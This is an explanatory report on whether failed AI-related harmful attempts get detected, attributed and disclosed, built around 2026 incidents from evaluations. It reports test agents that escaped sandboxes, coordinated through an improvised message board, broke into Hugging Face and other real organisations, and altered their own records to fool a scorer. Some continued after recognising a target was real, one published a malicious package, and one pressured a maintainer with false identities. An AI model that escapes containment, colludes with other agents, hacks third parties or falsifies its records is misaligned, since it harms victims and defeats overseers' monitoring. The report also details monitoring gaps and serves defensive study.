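# Would a failed harmful attempt involving AI be noticed? Intrusions, persuasion, weapons and AI agents acting on their own

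## What must happen before a failed attempt becomes a warning

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an event that does little or no harm but alerts people to a much larger danger. Many people expect such events before any catastrophe, because weaker systems arrive before stronger ones, clumsy users outnumber skilled ones, and both the weaker systems and the clumsy users will mostly fail. A commenter under *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports two versions of the argument. In one, "dumb models will try and fail many times" before a capable model succeeds. In the other, many people have the same dangerous tool, and the rashest of them tries it long before a careful person would. In both versions, people would have a series of small failures to learn from. However, *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of the book *If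 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), denies that the most capable systems would ever fail visibly.

If nobody notices a failed attempt, nobody can learn from it except perhaps the person who made it. UN India's *AI explained* describes what a United Nations panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers want reliable data before they write rules, but the technology may have moved on by the time enough data exists. For a government in that position, small failures are a large part of the evidence. If they stay hidden, the government has to wait longer for data, and it can mistake a lack of recorded attempts for safety when the attempts may simply have gone undetected.

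### Failed attempts and near-misses

A failed harmful attempt is an action, by an AI or by a person using one, that could have caused serious harm but did not. It can fail in three ways. Something may block it before it has any effect. The attacker may carry it out without achieving the aim, as when a group releases a bacterial culture and nobody falls ill. Or it may succeed only on a small scale, as when a thief empties one bank account with a method that would have worked on a million.

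An attempt can fail because a person blocks it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set a cybersecurity challenge for several AI agents. (The Next Web (2026) describes AI agents as systems that plan tasks, use digital tools and write software with only light human supervision.) According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, one agent left the exercise and tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

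Blocked attempts are the hardest kind to count. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, collected 22 documented incidents in which an agent acted, or tried to act, beyond what its operator allowed. Twenty had an effect outside those limits, and the other two were experiments that kept every effect inside a closed test environment. None of the 22 is a case in which a barrier just blocked the attempt. The reports also don't include how many blocked attempts came before the one that worked, and that number could be large. Bouke cites one study in which agents attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs and completed it in 41%, and another in which they attempted one in 23 of 25 runs and completed it in 3. Each pair of figures describes a single tested model, so neither represents agents in general, but they suggest how much a list of completed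 incidents can leave out. *The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly concludes, about a database of AI incidents, that a report is less likely to follow when someone quietly stops a harm in time.

A near-miss is a failed attempt that came close enough to serious harm to show how such harm could happen. Even a completed break-in can be a near-miss, depending on the catastrophe it is compared with. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that AI models it was testing had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), classes the breach as direct harm to property. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nate Soares, a co-author of the 2025 book, who called the same event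 a warning shot. Both descriptions fit, because the models reached internal data and credentials, a real loss to Hugging Face, but the breach fell short of an attack on a power grid or a hospital.

### From trace to recognition

Five things must happen before a failed attempt serves as a warning. The attempt must leave a trace, meaning any record or physical sign, whether or not anyone looks at it. Someone must notice from the trace that something is wrong (detection). Someone must establish who or what was responsible, including whether an AI took part and whether a person directed it (attribution). Those who know must tell the people affected, the authorities or the public (disclosure). People able to act must understand what the attempt shows about future danger (recognition). The order can vary a little, since a victim may announce a break-in before anyone knows who was behind it.

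In an invented case, a man pays for access to an AI agent and directs it to break into a water company, hoping to change the pump settings. The agent enters the billing department's computers with a stolen password and spends two nights looking for a route to the pumps. It finds none, and the man gives up.

The attempt leaves traces in two places. The water company's server logs each login, and the company that runs the model for its users (the provider) stores a transcript of what the model wrote and did. But the water company may erase its logs after thirty days, and a careful agent might erase them sooner. If the man had used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, there would be no provider, and any transcript would be only on his own machine.

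Then somebody has to read the trace. On the first night, the water company's security software raises two hundred alerts, and a tired technician closes the one that matters. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same burden on people who monitor AI systems. It cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The AI provider could also notice the attempt, since many providers use automatic classifiers to flag suspect text in their models' inputs and outputs, and review stored logs later. But the man told the agent that he was carrying out an authorised security test, and the classifiers let it pass. An auditor finds the odd logins three months later, a delay known as the detection lag.

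The auditor knows that someone used a stolen password. The login record does not show whether a person or a machine entered it, although commands arriving at an even pace all night would suggest a machine. The AI provider may have a transcript of the attack but be unable to identify the network that was attacked. Unless the two share their evidence, the case will be recorded as an ordinary password theft.

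Suppose they do compare notes. Nobody lost water or money, the water company's lawyers would rather not alarm its customers, and the new laws on AI incidents would probably not require anyone to report the attempt. As Sidhu and colleagues describe these laws, a "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires actual harm, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. California's SB 53 lists four reportable events. Three require death, injury or other actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act adopts the Californian definition. A man who got no further than the billing department seems to fall outside all of these laws. Ordinary data-breach law might still require the company to notify customers, but the notice need not mention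 AI.

Incidents reported to the authorities are not necessarily made public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Californian and New York laws don't require public disclosure, and that the European bodies that receive reports have no mandate to pool them or share them publicly.

Even if the water company publishes everything, the attempt becomes a warning only if somebody draws the right inference from it. Suppose the local paper reports that a hacker entered the billing system and that the water was never at risk. Readers conclude that the defences worked, and a regulator orders new passwords. But the case shows that a man with no skill of his own could use an AI model to intrude competently for two nights, and that he might have reached the pumps with a better model or a weaker network. *The myth of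 AI "warning shots" as cavalry* mainly argues that a disaster is a warning only to people who already have some idea of what it would mean. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that repetition dulls the effect, because an AI that tries a little harder or more competently than last time is not news.

The commenter on the forum essay goes further and calls "warning shot" a viciously circular term, because in practice it means whatever event happens to convince the speaker. The complaint is fair, and it is a good reason to ask about the five steps separately. Trace, detection, attribution and disclosure are matters of fact that one can look for, while recognition depends on how people interpret those facts. A participant in the forum discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* expects that people will gradually eliminate the other failures until only patient, treacherous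 ones remain, and thinks that whether those count as warnings depends entirely on "how much people are willing to generalize".

Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar series of filters that an incident must pass through to reach a public database. These include detection, attribution, a surviving record and disclosure, and end with the database's own rules on what to include. None of them corresponds to recognition, which is reasonable because a database can hold an entry that nobody with any power has understood. They also note that the biases at each stage multiply. The losses at the water company's five steps would multiply in the same way. If four in five of the attempts that reached each step passed it, only about one attempt in three would pass all five.

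A failed attempt must also be recognised in time to serve as a warning. Suppose the billing break-in happens in March, the auditor finds it in June, and the water regulator understands its significance in December. If another man with a better agent reaches another company's pumps in October, the March attempt has warned nobody. There was no warning window, the time between recognition of a failed attempt and the first attempt that succeeds in causing grave harm. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that a useful warning must come even earlier, before the point at which catastrophe becomes inevitable, and that people could pass that point without realising it.

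### Who acts, and who could be watching

The man in the invented case directed his agent, but in other attempts nobody directs the agent. Eurasia Review reports that three US agencies issued voluntary guidance in October 2026 that defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, with neither its operator nor an adversary directing it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of disclosed failures, also separates cases in which the agent itself acted from cases in which a person acted on its output. Whether an agent broke its limits during a test or during ordinary work matters just as much to who would notice.

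When a person uses an AI to do harm, the target may notice, and so may the provider if the model runs on the provider's computers. Suppliers, acquaintances and the police may come across physical preparations. If the person runs an open-weight model themselves, the provider won't see the attempt, but the others still might.

Testers observe an agent from the start of a test. An evaluation run is one recorded session in which a model receives a test task, and testers keep the transcripts, so they can later count any unauthorised actions. The UK institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, involving 19 separate actions, none of which caused harm. Its staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for products on sale. Outsiders learn of a test only when the agent strays onto their systems or the tester tells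 them. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes a 2026 case in which volunteer researchers came upon a fleet of agents running on the cloud service of the Chinese company Tencent. The agents were probing protected systems to learn which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. Tencent then confirmed that the activity came from evaluations of other companies' models.

In ordinary use, fewer people are watching, and they watch less closely. The user may look only at the finished work, the provider may never open the transcript, and a third party who is affected may not suspect an agent. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) looks for such cases in accounts and transcripts that users post online, so it can find only what a user noticed and chose to post. It also has to guard against doctored screenshots and exaggerated claims.

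Bouke's collection reflects this imbalance. Eighteen of the 22 incidents took place in evaluations or internal tests, three in training or evaluation environments that reached public services, and one in ordinary deployment. Bouke included only incidents with a first-hand report from a developer, an evaluator or a public body, and testers are the people who keep records and write such reports. The counts therefore don't show that agents misbehave mainly during tests.

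### The common view of the domains

A common view is that whether a failed attempt gets noticed depends on the kind of harm. On this view, intrusions are visible because computers keep logs and victims have good reason to read them. Manipulation is harder to notice because it changes many people slightly and none of them feels attacked. Weapons work stays secret until it succeeds. AI agents acting on their own don't belong to any one of these categories, since they too can break into computers or mislead people.

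The view has some support. Mengesha and colleagues judge that acute, dramatic and unmistakably AI-related events are the most likely to enter a public database, and slow, diffuse harms the least likely. They place terrorism cases in between because governments suppress them for national security reasons. Sidhu and colleagues note that providers may be unable to detect diffuse effects at all, and must then rely on reports from the people affected.

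But "visible", "diffuse" and "secret" describe different steps in how a failed attempt becomes a warning. An intrusion can be recorded in a log that nobody reads, or be discovered at once but mistaken for the work of a human thief. A persuasion campaign may leave thousands of public posts while its effect on opinion goes unmeasured. A secret weapons programme still has to buy and store equipment, and a failed release may leave a smell or make a neighbour sick. If the common view is right, victims should find intrusions quickly and know that an AI took part, covert persuasion should go unnoticed, and failed weapons attempts should be discovered only after one has succeeded.

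## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face: the victim noticed first

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the view that victims find intrusions quickly, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose models carried it out, have published detailed accounts. Hugging Face cut the intruder off after about two and a half days and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, which was running the agents, did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July. Its staff had by then seen agents break their limits in May, June and early July.

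### The test and the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent is given one vulnerability in a target program and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test with some safeguards off, to measure the most its models could do, and in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

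No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators believe some of them are impossible. Agents assigned one of these tasks rarely gave up, and many looked for another way to pass.

The agents could download software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. On 8 July they used it to reach the internet. Over the next few days they found passwords and access tokens that users of Hugging Face and other services had left exposed online. They also took over a poorly secured application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a dataset that one agent had uploaded caused a Hugging Face server to return some of its credentials. By that afternoon agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within another thirteen hours they had administrator-level control over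 several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July. The last agent action it recovered was from 14:14 UTC that day.

According to Hugging Face's summary of the damage, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

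### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's monitoring software uses a language model to separate real warnings from the many harmless ones each day. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the software detected the break-in by connecting several signals. People were slower to respond, and Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the software failed to pass the alert to the on-call team. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives a different account of whether the software connected the signals during the attack, but agrees that it did not rate the alert as serious enough.

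The agents had arrived on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend was part of the problem. The company dated the detection only to "earlier this week", so outsiders can't calculate the exact detection lag. It can't have been much longer than the about 58 hours between the first leak of credentials and the last recovered action.

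To find out what the intruder had done, the staff matched their own platform's logs with logs that the agents had left on the machine hosted by Modal, which the staff had retrieved while stopping the intrusion. This let them recover about 17,600 actions. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the staff first tried to analyse the material with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because of their safety guardrails. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers, and finished in hours a job that they say would usually take days. Much of the agents' traffic was encoded, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The staff reportedly found the rest after reproducing the key.

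The logs from the outside machine mattered a great deal because Hugging Face could have seen few of the early actions from its own systems. By noze's count, 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total, took place on 9 and 10 July, before any Hugging Face server had leaked anything. Hugging Face was also an unusually well-equipped victim, with AI monitoring already in place and the hardware to run a large model at short notice, neither of which the water company in the earlier example would have had.

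By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists the clues in the agents' behaviour, including many parallel actions, repeated steps and invented log entries. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It suggested in its disclosure that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model.

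This uncertainty affected what the public could learn. A developer had lost control of its own test, and nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. Yet as late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the event as a shift from AI-assisted hacking to operations led by AI, and Fortune (2026) discussed it alongside an autonomous ransomware attack. A reader that day could reasonably have concluded that criminals had acquired a powerful new tool. A government that prepared for that danger would not have done much about developers losing control of their tests.

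### Did the failed actions give the agents away?

Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and so many failures probably helped the monitoring software detect the intruder. SANS, a security-training organisation, reports that the early probes each looked too minor to justify escalation. A single probe would probably have gone unnoticed, but linking many of them together could reveal an attack.

However, they did not get people involved quickly. Saturday 11 July was the busiest day, with 7,677 actions, and the agents kept their access until Monday. The failures then hindered the staff's investigation. In *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit*, dyb relays Hugging Face's own summary that thousands of failed actions hid the path that worked. So the failures seem to have helped reveal that something was wrong, while making it harder to see what the agents had achieved.

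The agents also did little visible damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. No website went down and no files vanished, so users had nothing to complain about. A few days earlier, the agents had overloaded a server at OpenAI, and people investigated because the server stopped working.

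Hugging Face's success against a noisy intruder is weak evidence that it would catch one trying to stay hidden, because such an attacker would try fewer things. Specialists quoted by SANS advise companies to rehearse for an attack by a model that an adversary directs and tells to stay quiet.

### The earlier signs at OpenAI

OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had written a file to Artifactory as early as 20 April. On 8 May an agent in training received a task that required files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found the notes and added their own, turning Artifactory into a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May agents had used information from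 the board to reach the internet.

Around that date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. The practice continued. On 11 June, the company began training its persistent model with access to the same store, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which compiled its timeline from an OpenAI conference talk.

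On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and they kept it until their own activity overloaded the store late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store. On 6 July they told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC.

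OpenAI detected its agents' behaviour more than once. It says this did not raise a wider alarm partly because the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. It also says that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The response in July fits that explanation. Staff treated the outage as a security fault and repaired it competently, but the repair did not change the agents' tendency to look for another way out.

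OpenAI's automated monitoring of its models' reasoning had also concentrated on coding work inside the company and gave less attention to research tests. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that it runs many tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, The Straits Times). Reuters' sources also described notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and earlier tests in which the monitoring had been disconnected. Reuters could not establish whether either was linked to the July attack.

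OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote down their plans in plain terms, but OpenAI already knew the details of the incident when it made the claim. A faster alert would not have been enough on its own. On 27 June, staff received an alert, correctly identified its cause and let the test continue. OpenAI has since introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false.

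### How OpenAI found out

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, but these actions were not part of the Hugging Face break-in. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, still unaware of any connection with Hugging Face.

OpenAI found the connection by accident. On 20 July it discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It told OpenAI that its investigation had also turned up the same storage account, along with the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Each company had part of the evidence, and within hours of comparing it they could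 identify the source. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, which prompted other developers to search their own records.

If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI would probably still have found the credentials on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got in, and warned Hugging Face. But OpenAI began searching after the attack on its own systems triggered an alert. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, and OpenAI might have learned of its role only if Hugging Face had traced the server name to OpenAI.

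### Three accounts of the dates

Reuters published its report in late July, before either company had released a full timeline. The dates in the three accounts look inconsistent at first.

| | Reuters, in The Straits Times | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the intrusion | Escape attempt around 9 July, break-in on 11 July | Internet access on 8 July, break-in on 11 July | First recovered action on 9 July, break-in on 11 July |
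| OpenAI notices | Staff find clues in logs on 18–19 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Co-founder could not speak to events at OpenAI |
| First contact | On or around 20 July | 17 July as a customer, 20 July about the credentials | On or around 20 July, according to its co-founder |

The accounts differ mostly because they count different things. The agents left OpenAI's test environment on 8 or 9 July and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so either event can mark the start. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agent spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure, which fits an entry on 11 July. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company only to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Neither side knew then that the attack had come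 from OpenAI, so Hugging Face's co-founder, Thomas Wolf, and Reuters' other sources understandably did not count that exchange.

The sources disagree on some of the timing. noze reports that the agents were running commands with full control of the Modal-hosted application at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI puts the first confirmed control of that kind at 11:34. Tech Trenches says the containment was on 16 July, but that is the date of Hugging Face's announcement, and the recovered actions stop on 13 July.

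An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. She may have meant the date of the first contact or of the escape. OpenAI's own report later confirmed Reuters's main finding, that OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible until well after Hugging Face had contained them. By OpenAI's dates, it found out a week after the intrusion ended.

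### The outside investigation and the altered records

Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential material before publication, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text.

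They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, often to help the other agents.

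Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks they already believed to be impossible. Hugging Face had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

To check how complete their material was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimate that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Many transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These AI readers made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data for some time. They also tended to accept the attacking agents' view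 of events. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception, but are not confident they would have detected it.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered parts of the record of their own actions. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The investigators can't rule out that they missed subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in transcripts it supplied, unless those logs and the transcripts are different records. An investigator therefore can't assume that a transcript is accurate, and needs to compare it with a record the agent could not change. Hugging Face's platform logs could serve that purpose for the break-in, but no outside company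 held a comparable record of most of what the agents did inside OpenAI.

The investigation did not cover the events of May, OpenAI's handling of the earlier alerts or the attack on its own systems on 19 July, so the explanation for the missed signs still comes only from OpenAI and Reuters' unnamed sources. On 19 July the agents also obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alert that day. OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators a day later, and the investigators think it unlikely, but not impossible, that agents had edited it by then.

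## Break-ins found only when developers searched their own records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This led Anthropic, a competitor that also tests how well its models can hack, to check its own records. On 23 July it began searching the transcripts of those tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents, the earliest from April.

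On the first day of its search, Anthropic saw suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified all three incidents. It sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected anything. An April break-in went undetected for about 12 to 16 weeks, and Anthropic was searching for only the last day or two of that time.

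### What the models did

All six runs used capture-the-flag exercises supplied by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers. In these exercises, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

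In the most serious incident, Irregular's fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target and found the real company instead. Over four runs, it took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote that the system was real but continued.

In another incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and used well-known techniques to break into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the machine as unrelated to the exercise. In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

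### Why nobody had noticed

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. This reliance also made the transcripts easy to misread, because someone who believed the environment was sealed would read about Claude attacking a company and think it was doing the exercise as instructed.

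Like OpenAI, Anthropic had switched off safeguards for its tests, including the monitoring it applies to its public models. It watched some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a reasonable way to find out what a model does often, but it is poorly suited to finding something that happened in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic does not give the size of its sample. If it had drawn 1% of the transcripts at random, it would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six affected runs. A 10% sample would have raised the chance to 47%, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

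The two companies may also have had different ideas of what was normal. An unnamed source quoted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the tests were typically connected to the internet. If some of Irregular's staff expected the tests to be online, traffic to outside addresses would not have looked strange to them.

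### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic raised its count from three incidents to four after six weeks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the fourth, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts in July to save time, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which had also helped investigate OpenAI. The incident had gone undetected for at least six months.

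SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the model accidentally disabled its target by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. It tried eight times to leave the exercise but had no way to. It then found an outside organisation's machine, took a password from a file, gained administrator access and viewed one person's personal information. It also changed system settings to make access easier. A victim could notice such a change, but the published accounts don't say whether this one did.

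Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including ones from training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

That is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own records. But Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search, so finding them again was an easy test. Claude also judged the transcripts, in which Claude had often persuaded itself that it was doing nothing wrong, and it might accept the same reasoning when reading them. METR's investigation, which began with an eight-week agreement in September, should provide an outside check. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity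 incident with early version of Claude* says METR will be able to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information.

### The package that PyPI removed

The Mythos 5 incident differs from the others because somebody noticed part of it at the time. The model found instructions in its fictional target's files telling new developers to install a software package that did not exist. It reasoned that if it published a harmful package under that name, the target's computers would install it. To publish the package, it needed an account on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers download packages. The account required an email address, and the model thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, but eventually found an email provider that did not ask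 for one.

The package was on PyPI for about an hour, during which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malicious code. The package sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point Mythos 5 had set up, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

According to Anthropic, PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically, so the attempt was detected within about an hour, faster than any other incident in Anthropic's tests. But PyPI can remove a harmful package without knowing who wrote it, and nothing in Anthropic's description suggests PyPI knew that an AI had written this one and opened the account to upload it. PyPI would have had little reason to treat it differently from malware uploaded by a person. Anthropic discovered the AI's role only in its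 July search, and then told PyPI.

Without that search, the only remaining record of the incident would probably have been an entry in a list of deleted packages. A count of malicious uploads could have included it, but nobody looking for evidence of what AI agents do would have had a reason to pick it out.

Outsiders could identify the package once Anthropic had described it. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a newsletter on finding information online, recounts how a member of a group that looks for traces of AI agents on the web identified it as mlflow-ui. He seems to have done so in early August, days after Anthropic's announcement. The traces were public before then, but apparently nobody had linked them to an AI. Judging by its web address, Hakan's article about the incident for the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* is about a man from Vienna who stopped the software. A person may therefore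 have been involved in a removal that Anthropic describes as automatic.

### Gemini's intrusions and the Indian advisory

In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Irregular, which had run that test too, told Sabin that the cause was the same security problem that had affected other developers' models. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company, and it got into the other two with credentials it had found in a public code repository.

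Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic had searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement and notified Irregular of its findings on 27 July, so Google may well have learned of the Gemini intrusions as a result of Anthropic's search. No published account confirms this sequence, and Irregular was also running its own investigation. If the sequence is right, a single discovery at OpenAI on 20 July brought all of these cases to light.

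Google told the three companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the authorities. It did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal asked, about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reports Google's explanation that the intrusions did no damage and resembled a "bug bounty", a scheme in which a company invites hackers to find and report its weaknesses for a reward. The comparison is weak because these companies had invited nobody, and Google could not have told them about the intrusions before late July, at least eight weeks after they happened. None of the accounts says whether the companies had noticed anything themselves.

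More cases became public on 15 October, when CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory. Rediff's *CERT-In issues critical alert over rogue AI agents* identifies it as CIAD-2026-0049, *AI Agents as Attack Vectors*. AI companies had voluntarily told CERT-In that their agents, during research and evaluation, had entered the live systems of several Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. The agents used credentials that people had left exposed in application settings, public code repositories and loosely configured cloud accounts. Aryan, in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, reports that agents found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations, so at least one weakness stayed open after an agent first exploited it.

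CERT-In found that none of these organisations had detected the access. Hindustan Times quotes the advisory as saying that they "could not detect the unauthorised access on their own", and adds that they learned of it only when the AI companies told them after internal reviews. Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* says instead that "most" of the organisations were unaware. The other reports agree on "none", and one of them quotes the advisory directly, so "most" is probably a loose paraphrase. (The advisory also covers criminals who use AI tools, whom CERT-In found through its own investigations.)

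NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* notes that Indian organisations must report a cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it. For these victims, the six hours began only when an AI company contacted them.

### Three days at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own incident much sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers the test during which an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of the test's 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

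On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had submitted. Within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The incident went undetected for about three days at most, compared with months for Anthropic's April and January incidents.

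AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The alert came from its general network monitoring, which worked regardless of what anyone believed about the exercise. AISI could easily identify the source of the suspicious traffic because it came from AISI's own machine and the transcript was at hand. Hugging Face's staff could see an intruder but had no access to the transcripts that would have identified it.

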